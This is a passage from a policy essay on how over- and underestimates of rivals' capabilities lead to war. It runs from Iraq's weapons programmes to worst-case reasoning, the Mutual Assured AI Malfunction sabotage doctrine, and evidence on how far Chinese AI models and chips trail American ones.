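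The underestimate also weakened the American attack. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began, and inspectors later found more than twenty sites. A government that does not know about a programme has no reason to attack it, and does not know what to bomb if it goes to war for another reason.

Bas and Coe (2016) assume that Iraq would have built a bomb if the war had not interrupted it, and that the programme did not cause the war. The United States and its allies fought because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Without that invasion, they might have missed the threat until Iraq had nuclear weapons, because they underestimated the programme. The discovery of the programme did not lead to a new attack, because the ceasefire gave inspectors the right to search Iraq and dismantle what they found.

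It did change how analysts treated a lack of evidence. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon before the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive programme. The main physical evidence for the claim was the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying, but Energy Department experts doubted that they were for enriching uranium.

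After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the main judgements in the 2002 estimate were overstated or unsupported. In 2005 the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that analysts had reversed the burden of proof and wanted evidence that Iraq did not have weapons programmes. The commission traced this partly to the underestimate of 1991. In Britain, Lord Butler's review (2004) also found that overreaction to past errors had influenced some assessments.

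During four years without inspectors, suspicion of Iraq grew while little new information arrived, as Bas and Coe's formula describes. But the formula assumes that the programme exists and keeps advancing. Iraq had stopped its programme, a possibility the analysts hardly considered.

Saddam Hussein made it easier for the United States to overestimate his arsenal. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons. Overestimating his arsenal could help to deter Iran, because another war with Iraq would have been terrible for Iran. But it gave the United States a reason to attack, because the United States expected to win quickly.

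Good Authority reports that since the 1960s, American intelligence agencies have underestimated the progress of nuclear programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated it, and calls Iraq in 2003 a major exception. Most of those underestimates did not lead to a war, but the overestimate of Iraq's programme preceded an invasion. One case is not enough to estimate how often overestimates lead to war, but it suggests that how often an error occurs is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

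### Would Bush have invaded anyway?

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) apply their theory to the invasion. They argue that the United States attacked without conclusive evidence because it could not rule out that Iraq was arming and expected a war to be effective at a low cost. Their account explains how a government could rationally act on a mistaken estimate.

The timing raises doubts about whether the estimate mattered. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. President George W. Bush asked for a new war plan in November 2001, more than ten months before the National Intelligence Estimate. In July 2002 the head of British intelligence returned from Washington and reported that intelligence and facts "were being fixed around the policy", according to the minutes of a meeting with Tony Blair, the prime minister. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense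 secretary, said in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons as the one reason for war that everyone in the bureaucracy could agree on. The administration's other reasons were Saddam's support for terrorism and his treatment of Iraqis.

Better information also arrived before the attack but did not stop it. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The British inquiry under John Chilcot (2016) found that peaceful options had not run out, and that the government had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified. Even the 2002 estimate did not describe an Iraqi bomb as imminent, so by Bas and Coe's logic, Washington should have kept monitoring Iraq.

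The official American inquiries cannot settle whether mistaken intelligence led to the invasion of Iraq. The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used them. Bush said in December 2005 that removing Saddam had been the right decision even though much of the intelligence was wrong, but he was defending an unpopular war and had reason to say so.

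Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), doubts that better analysis would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. He thinks it would mainly have made them less certain, since Saddam had hidden weapons before and was behaving as if he still did. With the hypothetical figures used above, cutting q from 0.9 to 0.5 would not have prevented an attack, because 0.5 is still above the threshold of 0.25. Preventing it would have required a correct conclusion that the programme had ended, or a much higher estimate of what the attacker would lose in a war.

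The administration greatly underestimated the cost of the war. At the end of 2002, the White House budget director suggested that it might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The United States eventually spent more than $800 billion in Iraq and lost nearly 4,500 soldiers, mostly in the years after it defeated the Iraqi army. An accurate forecast of the insurgency might have done more to prevent the invasion than an accurate account of Iraq's nuclear programme.

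Still, Bush needed support that he might not have won by citing other motives. Congress authorized force ten days after the intelligence estimate, following a debate mainly about Iraq's weapons, and Blair had told Parliament that the purpose was disarmament. If the agencies had reported that Iraq had no nuclear programme and no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, Blair would have struggled to take Britain to war, and many members of Congress would have had little reason to vote for it. The overestimate probably wasn't why Bush wanted to remove Saddam, but it made the invasion much easier to justify.

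## Worst-case reasoning about a rival's AI

Jervis thought better analysis would mainly have left the American intelligence agencies less certain about Iraq's weapons. But less certainty might not have restrained a government planning for the worst outcome it could not rule out. Leaders who plan this way can turn an unbiased estimate of a rival's AI into an overestimate.

### How a range becomes an overestimate

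Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China in AI. American analysts correctly estimate the lead at six months, but think it could be anywhere from zero to twelve. An official who plans for the worst case prepares for no lead, and so acts as if China were six months further along than it is.

Chinese officials can also plan for the worst case. If they too think the American lead is between zero and twelve months, they plan for twelve. The American government then prepares for no lead and the Chinese government for a twelve-month lead, although both have the same evidence and the same best guess.

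The exaggeration grows when planners add one cautious assumption to another. To judge the danger from a rival's AI, they might have to estimate how many chips it has, how good its algorithms are, how quickly its army would adopt a new model and whether its leaders would use it to attack. If they assume the worst fifth of the possibilities on each of the four questions, and the answers are unrelated, the chance that all four assumptions are right is 1 in 625. The chance would be higher if the answers were linked, as they might be if more chips helped the rival find better algorithms. Each assumption looks reasonable by itself, so the planners may not notice how unlikely the combination is. The US Air Force reached its forecast of Soviet bombers in much the same way.

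Planning for the worst is often sensible. A government that isn't sure whether a rival's AI can break into its power stations loses little by repairing their software early, and the repairs don't threaten anyone. An attack is far more expensive and gives the rival a reason to hit back.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects AI to encourage worst-case assumptions, because companies and armies can use the same technology and both are competing hard. He writes that a state might feel compelled to strike first, even with incomplete information, if it believed that a rival's AI was close to neutralizing the state's nuclear deterrent.

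### When the worst case has no limit

The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond as if Pakistani scientists were certainly helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, even if the chance was only 1 percent. Under the attack-threshold rule, a government attacks if q × s × L is greater than C, where q is the chance that the threat is real, s is the chance that a strike would work, L is the loss if the rival succeeds, and C is the loss from attacking. If s is 0.8 and C is 20, a 1 percent chance that the threat is real justifies an attack only if L is more than 2,500, which is 25 times its value in the earlier example.

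People who believe a rival could use superintelligence to rule the world forever, or could lose control of it and kill everyone, can make L as large as they like, and then even a tiny q is enough. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that if people may imagine any capability the laws of physics allow, they can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

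Fearon responds by looking for limits on what AGI could do. It could not predict where a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. It also could not predict whether the United States and China would be at war in a given year, because too many small, unobserved events would affect the outcome. A strike on all of a rival's nuclear weapons would involve thousands of uncertain steps, so he doesn't see how AGI could even estimate the strike's chance of success.

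If Fearon is right, L has an upper limit for any state with well-protected nuclear weapons, because that state could still deter an invasion. He gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but is fairly secure against invasion by much stronger countries because of its nuclear forces.

A leader who fears the worst outcome of waiting should also consider the worst outcome of attacking, which between nuclear powers is nuclear war. Worst-case reasoning is most likely to lead to an attack when leaders assume the worst about the rival's programme but are optimistic about their own strike, as the Bush administration was about invading Iraq.

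Leaders can be just as inconsistent about the risks of their own AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials who fear losing the race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of a superintelligence. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

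### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to fear the worst from a rival's superintelligence, and they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way to make that fear less dangerous. They argue that a state with a superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, or destroy them if it lost control. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would try to dominate the others.

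Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each can sabotage a rival's AI projects, because large data centres are hard to protect. They compare it with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. But under MAD a state retaliates after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM it acts on an estimate of what its rival is about to achieve. They write that a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so a false belief would have the same effect as a true one.

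The clearest trigger they suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at once, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

Rivals would need to detect such a project early. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to provide some of the information, but they also want inspections, so that nobody sabotages a data centre that only runs consumer services. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missiles. An AI inspector might one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project follows the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make clear in advance how they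 would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities, so that sabotage is less likely to grow into a wider war.

### False alarms and missed warnings

In an August 2025 AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. A state might respond to a false alarm by sabotaging a harmless project and provoke retaliation, or it might miss a real warning and let its rival reach superintelligence unopposed. MAIM could therefore fail whether states overestimated or underestimated each other.

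False alarms are especially hard to avoid if real threats are rare. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a state watches 100 large AI projects abroad, one of which is a bid for dominance. A warning sign appears in 90 percent of real bids but also in 5 percent of ordinary projects. The state should then expect about five false alarms and at most one correct one. It could ask for two independent signs before acting:

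| Evidence needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting the real bid | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 90% | About 5 | About 15% |
| Two independent signs | 81% | About 0.25 | About 77% |

Waiting for a second sign removes most of the false alarms but nearly doubles the chance of missing the real bid, from 10 to 19 percent. It also takes time, and Arnold expects AI to advance in rapid spurts, so the second sign might appear only after the breakthrough. The signs may not be independent, because a state that wanted to look weak could hide both.

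States would also have to monitor many laboratories, since Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States developing frontier models, each decentralized to some degree. Spying on them could itself cause a confrontation, because a state that learns how far along its rival is may also learn how to catch up, and the rival might see the monitoring as theft. Arnold wants states to track algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, as well as chips and data centres, and to set clear thresholds for action. He still considers MAIM a necessary starting point.

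Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems. In their view, MAIM reduces them by adding inspections and clearer warnings. AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, published both their reply and Arnold's essay.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a government could misread a data centre and attack it even if it had never heard of MAIM. But a doctrine of sabotage can change how a government responds to a false alarm. They expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as self-defence. If that happens, a government that acts on a doubtful estimate will face less political backlash. In the attack-threshold rule, this lowers C, so a smaller q is enough to justify an attack.

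### Would the threat deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM's implications for the competition between the United States and China. They questioned whether threats of sabotage would work even with good information. Their central objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as it would if a rival sabotaged it, since it loses the programme either way.

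An example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, the programme costs 10, and sabotage would stop it 80% of the time. Continuing is then worth 10 on average (a 20% chance of 100, minus the cost of 10), while stopping before spending the money is worth 0. To deter the state, sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time or, at the same 80% success rate, do more than 12.5 in damage beyond the loss of the programme. But more damaging sabotage would also do more harm if a false alarm triggered it.

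Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it did not stop the programme. A state that feared sabotage would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. Its rivals could increase the pressure in steps, and could direct their threats at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, to push the state towards safer ones. If the state protected its data centres anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence that it was belligerent.

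A state might protect its data centres because it fears sabotage, which states threaten under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A rival that assumed the worst would mistake this defensive step for proof of a bid for dominance, as in Jervis's spiral model.

Other critics doubt that MAIM has a clear enough red line. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that states under MAD know what they are responding to, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years.

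They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a foreign government would find it much harder to tell whether people were still directing the research in a rival's laboratory.

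Wildeford and his co-author, Oscar Delaney, also question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. If it could not, a government that believed in MAIM would be threatening sabotage to prevent a decisive advantage that neither country was going to gain.

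### Does uncertainty cause war or prevent it?

Sarah Kreps favours a quick, fairly open race because of the danger of worst-case reasoning. In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, she draws on Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. States that cannot tell whether a new capability is for attack or defence assume the worst and build up their own forces. They may also strike before they fall behind. Kreps thinks this danger will last as long as the murky period before AGI, so a shorter period would be safer.

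She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other. Cuba is an awkward example, because better intelligence had let Washington expose Khrushchev's bluff about his missiles a year earlier. It fits her argument better as a case of uncertainty about intentions, since Khrushchev misjudged how the United States would respond.

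Kreps hopes that AGI will eventually help leaders avoid such mistakes by simulating how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, but concedes that it could also reinforce leaders' false assumptions. Openness is difficult too, because a state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival does not, and China might prefer secrecy.

Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the volume, agrees with Kreps that perceptions matter but is less worried about uncertainty. He argues that the risk of war depends less on how close a country is to AGI than on how close leaders believe it is and what they expect AGI to do. A mistaken belief could therefore give a state a motive to attack, but its leaders would still have to decide that force was a good idea. Mueller thinks leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, so a less predictable world may not be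 much more violent. China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it.

Kreps and Mueller disagree most about whether an uncertain leader will consider it riskier to attack or to wait. Leaders who can live with the status quo have good reason to avoid a gamble, but those who expect disaster if they wait may prefer to take one. Mueller accepts this, citing Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 out of desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to decisively lose the race to AGI. Leaders are therefore more likely to keep the peace when they doubt that an attack would work than when they doubt that their country will survive without one.

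Mueller is more concerned about small attacks that a state can deny. A government that expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation, and a small attack could still grow into a war.

Fearon also thinks uncertainty could restrain leaders. If AI made it easier to break into military networks, commanders could never be sure their own systems would work, and any complicated operation would become riskier to start. He calls this a mild force for peace if both sides are about equally vulnerable. He considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

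Even if nuclear deterrence survives, fear of losing it can drive an arms race. Fearon notes that Russia's concern about American missile defences appears to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences could not stop. AI could give states similar reasons to build new weapons long before it threatened their existing ones.

Mueller points out that a state that already had AGI might also attack to preserve its advantage over its rivals. He cites *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

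The attack-threshold rule suggests this could be tempting because such a state may expect AGI to make its attack more effective, which would raise s, and to protect it from retaliation, which would lower C. If it overestimated how quickly a rival was catching up, it might attack to save a monopoly that was not about to end.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The complacency about superintelligence that they describe may help keep the peace, but it also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. That complacency might not last, and they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself at an explosive rate.

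Some leaders already sound less complacent. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president who believes this is less likely to ignore a rival's progress, but the slogan does not amount to a plan to attack.

### What simulations add

No government has yet faced a crisis over AGI, so researchers have used role-playing exercises to study one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants had to recommend a course of action to the US president in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

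The participants had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They disagreed about what to do partly because they disagreed about what the first country to reach AGI would gain. Their views on this affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. Participants who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage and seek an understanding with China.

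The participants had all read the same reports about China, so these results support Mueller's view that expectations about AGI matter in addition to estimates of a rival's progress. But six discussions cannot show how likely a war would be. And because the exercise simulated an American decision, it did not test how Chinese leaders would respond.

Two Moonshots also cannot show whether bias or uncertainty matters more, because every run used the same scenario. Researchers could test this by telling some groups that China was 12 months from AGI, others that it was 36 months away, and others that it could be anywhere from 12 to 60 months away, a range whose midpoint is 36 months. If the groups given the range behaved like those told "12 months", they would be planning for the worst.

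Robot Insurgency, another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, simulated a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Before they could shape an international response, participants needed to establish who or what was responsible, which even an accurate estimate of China's AI capabilities would not have shown.

The strategy game Intelligence Rising typically has four teams, which represent governments and other important players in the AI race, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). In the game, governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers say this concern has been growing. They based their findings on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without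 stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

The game gives some reason to worry about the laggard in a race, but it doesn't show that misjudgement caused the attacks, because teams that thought they were falling behind may have been right. The developers also designed the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so players take it for granted that AI may transform the world. Real leaders may doubt this, and unlike players, they would have to live with the consequences of a war.

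### Bias, uncertainty and better observation

How much bias and uncertainty matter depends on how officials use an estimate. Suppose China is six months behind, and an American official starts an emergency programme whenever the worst plausible case puts China within two months:

| Analysts' best guess of China's lag | Margin of error either way | Worst case | Emergency programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
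| 6 months (correct) | 1 month | 5 months | No |
| 6 months (correct) | 5 months | 1 month | Yes |
| 3 months (overestimate of China) | 1 month | 2 months | Yes |
| 9 months (underestimate of China) | 5 months | 4 months | No |

For this official, an extra month of uncertainty has the same effect as overestimating China by another month. Underestimating China by three months cancels three months of uncertainty, which can prevent a false alarm but can also hide a real threat.

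An official who plans on the best guess is affected by bias in the estimate but not by the uncertainty around it. One who wants to avoid a confrontation might plan on the low end of the range, and so underestimate China because of the same uncertainty that alarms an official who plans for the worst. A bias towards overestimating China makes all three more alarmed, whereas uncertainty can make one more alarmed and another less. Kreps is therefore right to worry about uncertainty if leaders usually plan for the worst, but it is less dangerous if they don't.

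More information usually reduces uncertainty, but it prevents false alarms only if it rules out the worst cases. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage suggests accounting for how a country uses its computing power, so that little "dark compute", or computing power with no known use, remains. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors knew how 950,000 of them were being used, rivals could conclude that any secret project used at most 50,000, even if they knew nothing else about it.

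This would not limit what a better algorithm could do with those 50,000 chips. The count could also be wrong because, as Brundage points out, a country may operate a data centre on another country's territory. Inspectors would also need access, and both governments would want to protect their military and commercial secrets.

To find a bias, analysts have to compare their old forecasts with what happened, as Wohlstetter did with American forecasts of Soviet missiles. They have more chances to do this with AI, because companies often release new models within months of each other, while Cold War analysts sometimes waited years to check a forecast. A record of forecasts and test results would show whether analysts tended to err in one direction, but it would provide little evidence about models that a state kept secret.

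Such a record would also miss exaggerated beliefs about what AGI could do in a war. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. But he notes that governments influence these beliefs less than AI companies do, and the companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investment.

A government can also limit how vulnerable it would be if its estimate turned out to be wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to deter conflict by making American AI development more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative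 to threatening preventive war.

Under the attack-threshold rule, a country that could withstand a rival's AGI would have a smaller L, and so less reason to attack on a doubtful forecast. Mueller adds that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to other countries, although they may make AI development less efficient. These measures take time to build, and a government that underestimates its rival may see no reason to start.

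## Which way estimates of American and Chinese AI err now

In July 2026 an official could have found estimates that Chinese AI was five weeks or eleven months behind American AI. Both appear in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), in which the pseudonymous writer scaling01 used two indices to compare American models with Kimi K3, the new Chinese model that had just surprised Washington. The testing company Artificial Analysis bases more than half of its index on coding and on tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and adjusts for their difficulty, much as CAISI does. Epoch AI had not yet scored Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated an ECI score from the first test results.

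| How scaling01 measured the lag | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, time for Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview | 11 |

The first four figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3. The last is a forecast, counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Such a forecast gives a longer lag than the backward-looking method whenever the laggard improves more slowly than the leader. Suppose the leader has 20 points and gains 2 a month, while the laggard has 10 and gains 1. The laggard is where the leader was five months ago, but it needs ten months to reach the leader's present score.

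### The record in months and percentages

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. But the average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year the best models had been gaining. The two estimates for 2026 probably differ because progress comes in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in score grows immediately, even if the older American model that matches the Chinese one is only four months old.

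CAISI's estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones fell from eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring to six for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July. Some of that drop may come from a change in the tests. CAISI measured V4 Pro partly on abstract reasoning, where the model scored 46 percent against 79 for GPT-5.5, but left that subject out of its assessment of GLM-5.2.

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. China Daily called their later figure of 3 percent the lowest on record, although the same article mentions that Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 percent in March. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, summarized the Stanford finding as near parity. A month later, CAISI measured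 a lag of eight months.

Such figures can both be right, because good models all score near the top on an easy test. When CAISI tested models on one set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90.4 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 percent. V4 Pro was only about five points behind, but it got roughly twice as many questions wrong. An official who reads only the percentages is likely to overestimate Chinese models.

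### What pushes the estimates up or down

Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. On a public set of software problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and the American model GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The unpublished test may be harder, but tuning would produce this pattern, and anyone who relied on public tests would then overestimate the Chinese model.

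Companies also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best, on 19 of them. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber, biological or chemical abilities. Kimi K3 did less well when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. But Kimi K3 ranked first in the world at building web pages.

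Tuning can't explain all of Kimi K3's success. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a test of office work that uses only private files. Moonshot could not have trained on those files, so analysts who dismissed every good Chinese result as tuning would have underestimated the model.

Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, gives a model real abilities, so a good score may accurately measure what the model can do today. But it is a mistake to assume that its developer could have got there alone and will keep improving at the same speed if the rival cuts off access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 is weak at building cyber exploits. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. scaling01 noticed that Chinese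 companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, but thought this might also be because it is easier to follow than to lead.

Open release makes Chinese AI easier to test but also more conspicuous. China Daily points out that over 30 days DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. That is good evidence that developers like the model, perhaps because it is cheap, but not that it is as capable as the best American ones.

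American companies withhold some of their strongest models, which makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so if Chinese companies release their models immediately, measuring China's lag from the announcement makes it at least six weeks too short. Chinese companies probably don't release immediately, but scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the United States adds about a month to the true gap. scaling01 also suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding better models. If so, people in both countries who judged by released models underestimated American AI.

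### Chinese chips and Chinese engineering

Measurements of computing power show a much wider gap than tests of models do. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in August satellite images to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside.

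Cottier and Bye estimated that the Chinese site at Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 36,000 and 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3 and 12 percent as much capacity. They found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Comparing two sites doesn't give the ratio between two countries, since Horinger had used only about a tenth of the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare production instead, and expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. But Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026.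 That is twelve times Horinger's capacity, and more than the combined capacity of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March, about 690,000 H100s. Counting only the chips inside China would have badly underestimated the computing power Chinese companies could use, at least until Washington restricted such rentals in November.

Chinese companies have few chips but stay within about half a year of the Americans, possibly because their engineers get more out of each chip. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was among the world's best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. An American official who looks only at China's chip shortage may therefore underestimate its engineers.

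But we would also expect the same results if Chinese companies depended heavily on American technology. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the AI industry, lists smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models as three sources of their recent success. An official who looks only at the test scores may overestimate what Chinese companies can do without this help. An official could also make both mistakes at once, by exaggerating how close Chinese models are to American ones while undervaluing the skill of the people who built them.

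Kimi K3 doesn't fit the common picture of Chinese efficiency very well. It is the largest open-weight model yet, and on Artificial Analysis's office-work test it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. But Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8 in another comparison.

The new American restrictions may help distinguish between these explanations. If the Chinese lag grows to nine months, as Ahmed reports it might, Chinese companies probably did need American chips and outputs. If it stays at around six, their engineers deserve more of the credit. The test is imperfect because the lag could also grow if American companies sped up.

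### What American officials and analysts say

In May 2025, before DeepSeek's updated R1 came out, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, gave the same range in June. On Epoch AI's index, the updated R1 scored slightly below OpenAI's o1, which had come out just over five months earlier, so both estimates were about right.

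Jeffrey Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, after starting to ship them in quantity only in 2025. Huawei may have built some of them from stockpiled foreign parts, and those chips would not count as its own production. Even so, Kessler seems to have underestimated how many chips Huawei could supply.

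By the summer of 2026, according to Axios, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3's lag on the ECI was roughly five or six months, just below that range, so the estimates had slightly understated China's progress. Some analysts then overstated it. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". That was fair for web-page design, but not for mathematics or cyber operations. Fedasiuk's remark to Chow that nobody really knew what was going on fits the evidence better.

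These examples don't show a steady bias in Washington. Estimates of models were roughly right in 2025 and slightly too low in early 2026, and some analysts' estimates were too high for a few weeks in July.

CAISI may not be neutral. The Decoder says it probably has a political agenda, and CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". An agency with that task might prefer to find that American products are better, or might equally prefer an alarming result that brought it more money. But its estimates of six and eight months are close to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven, which makes a large bias in either direction less likely.

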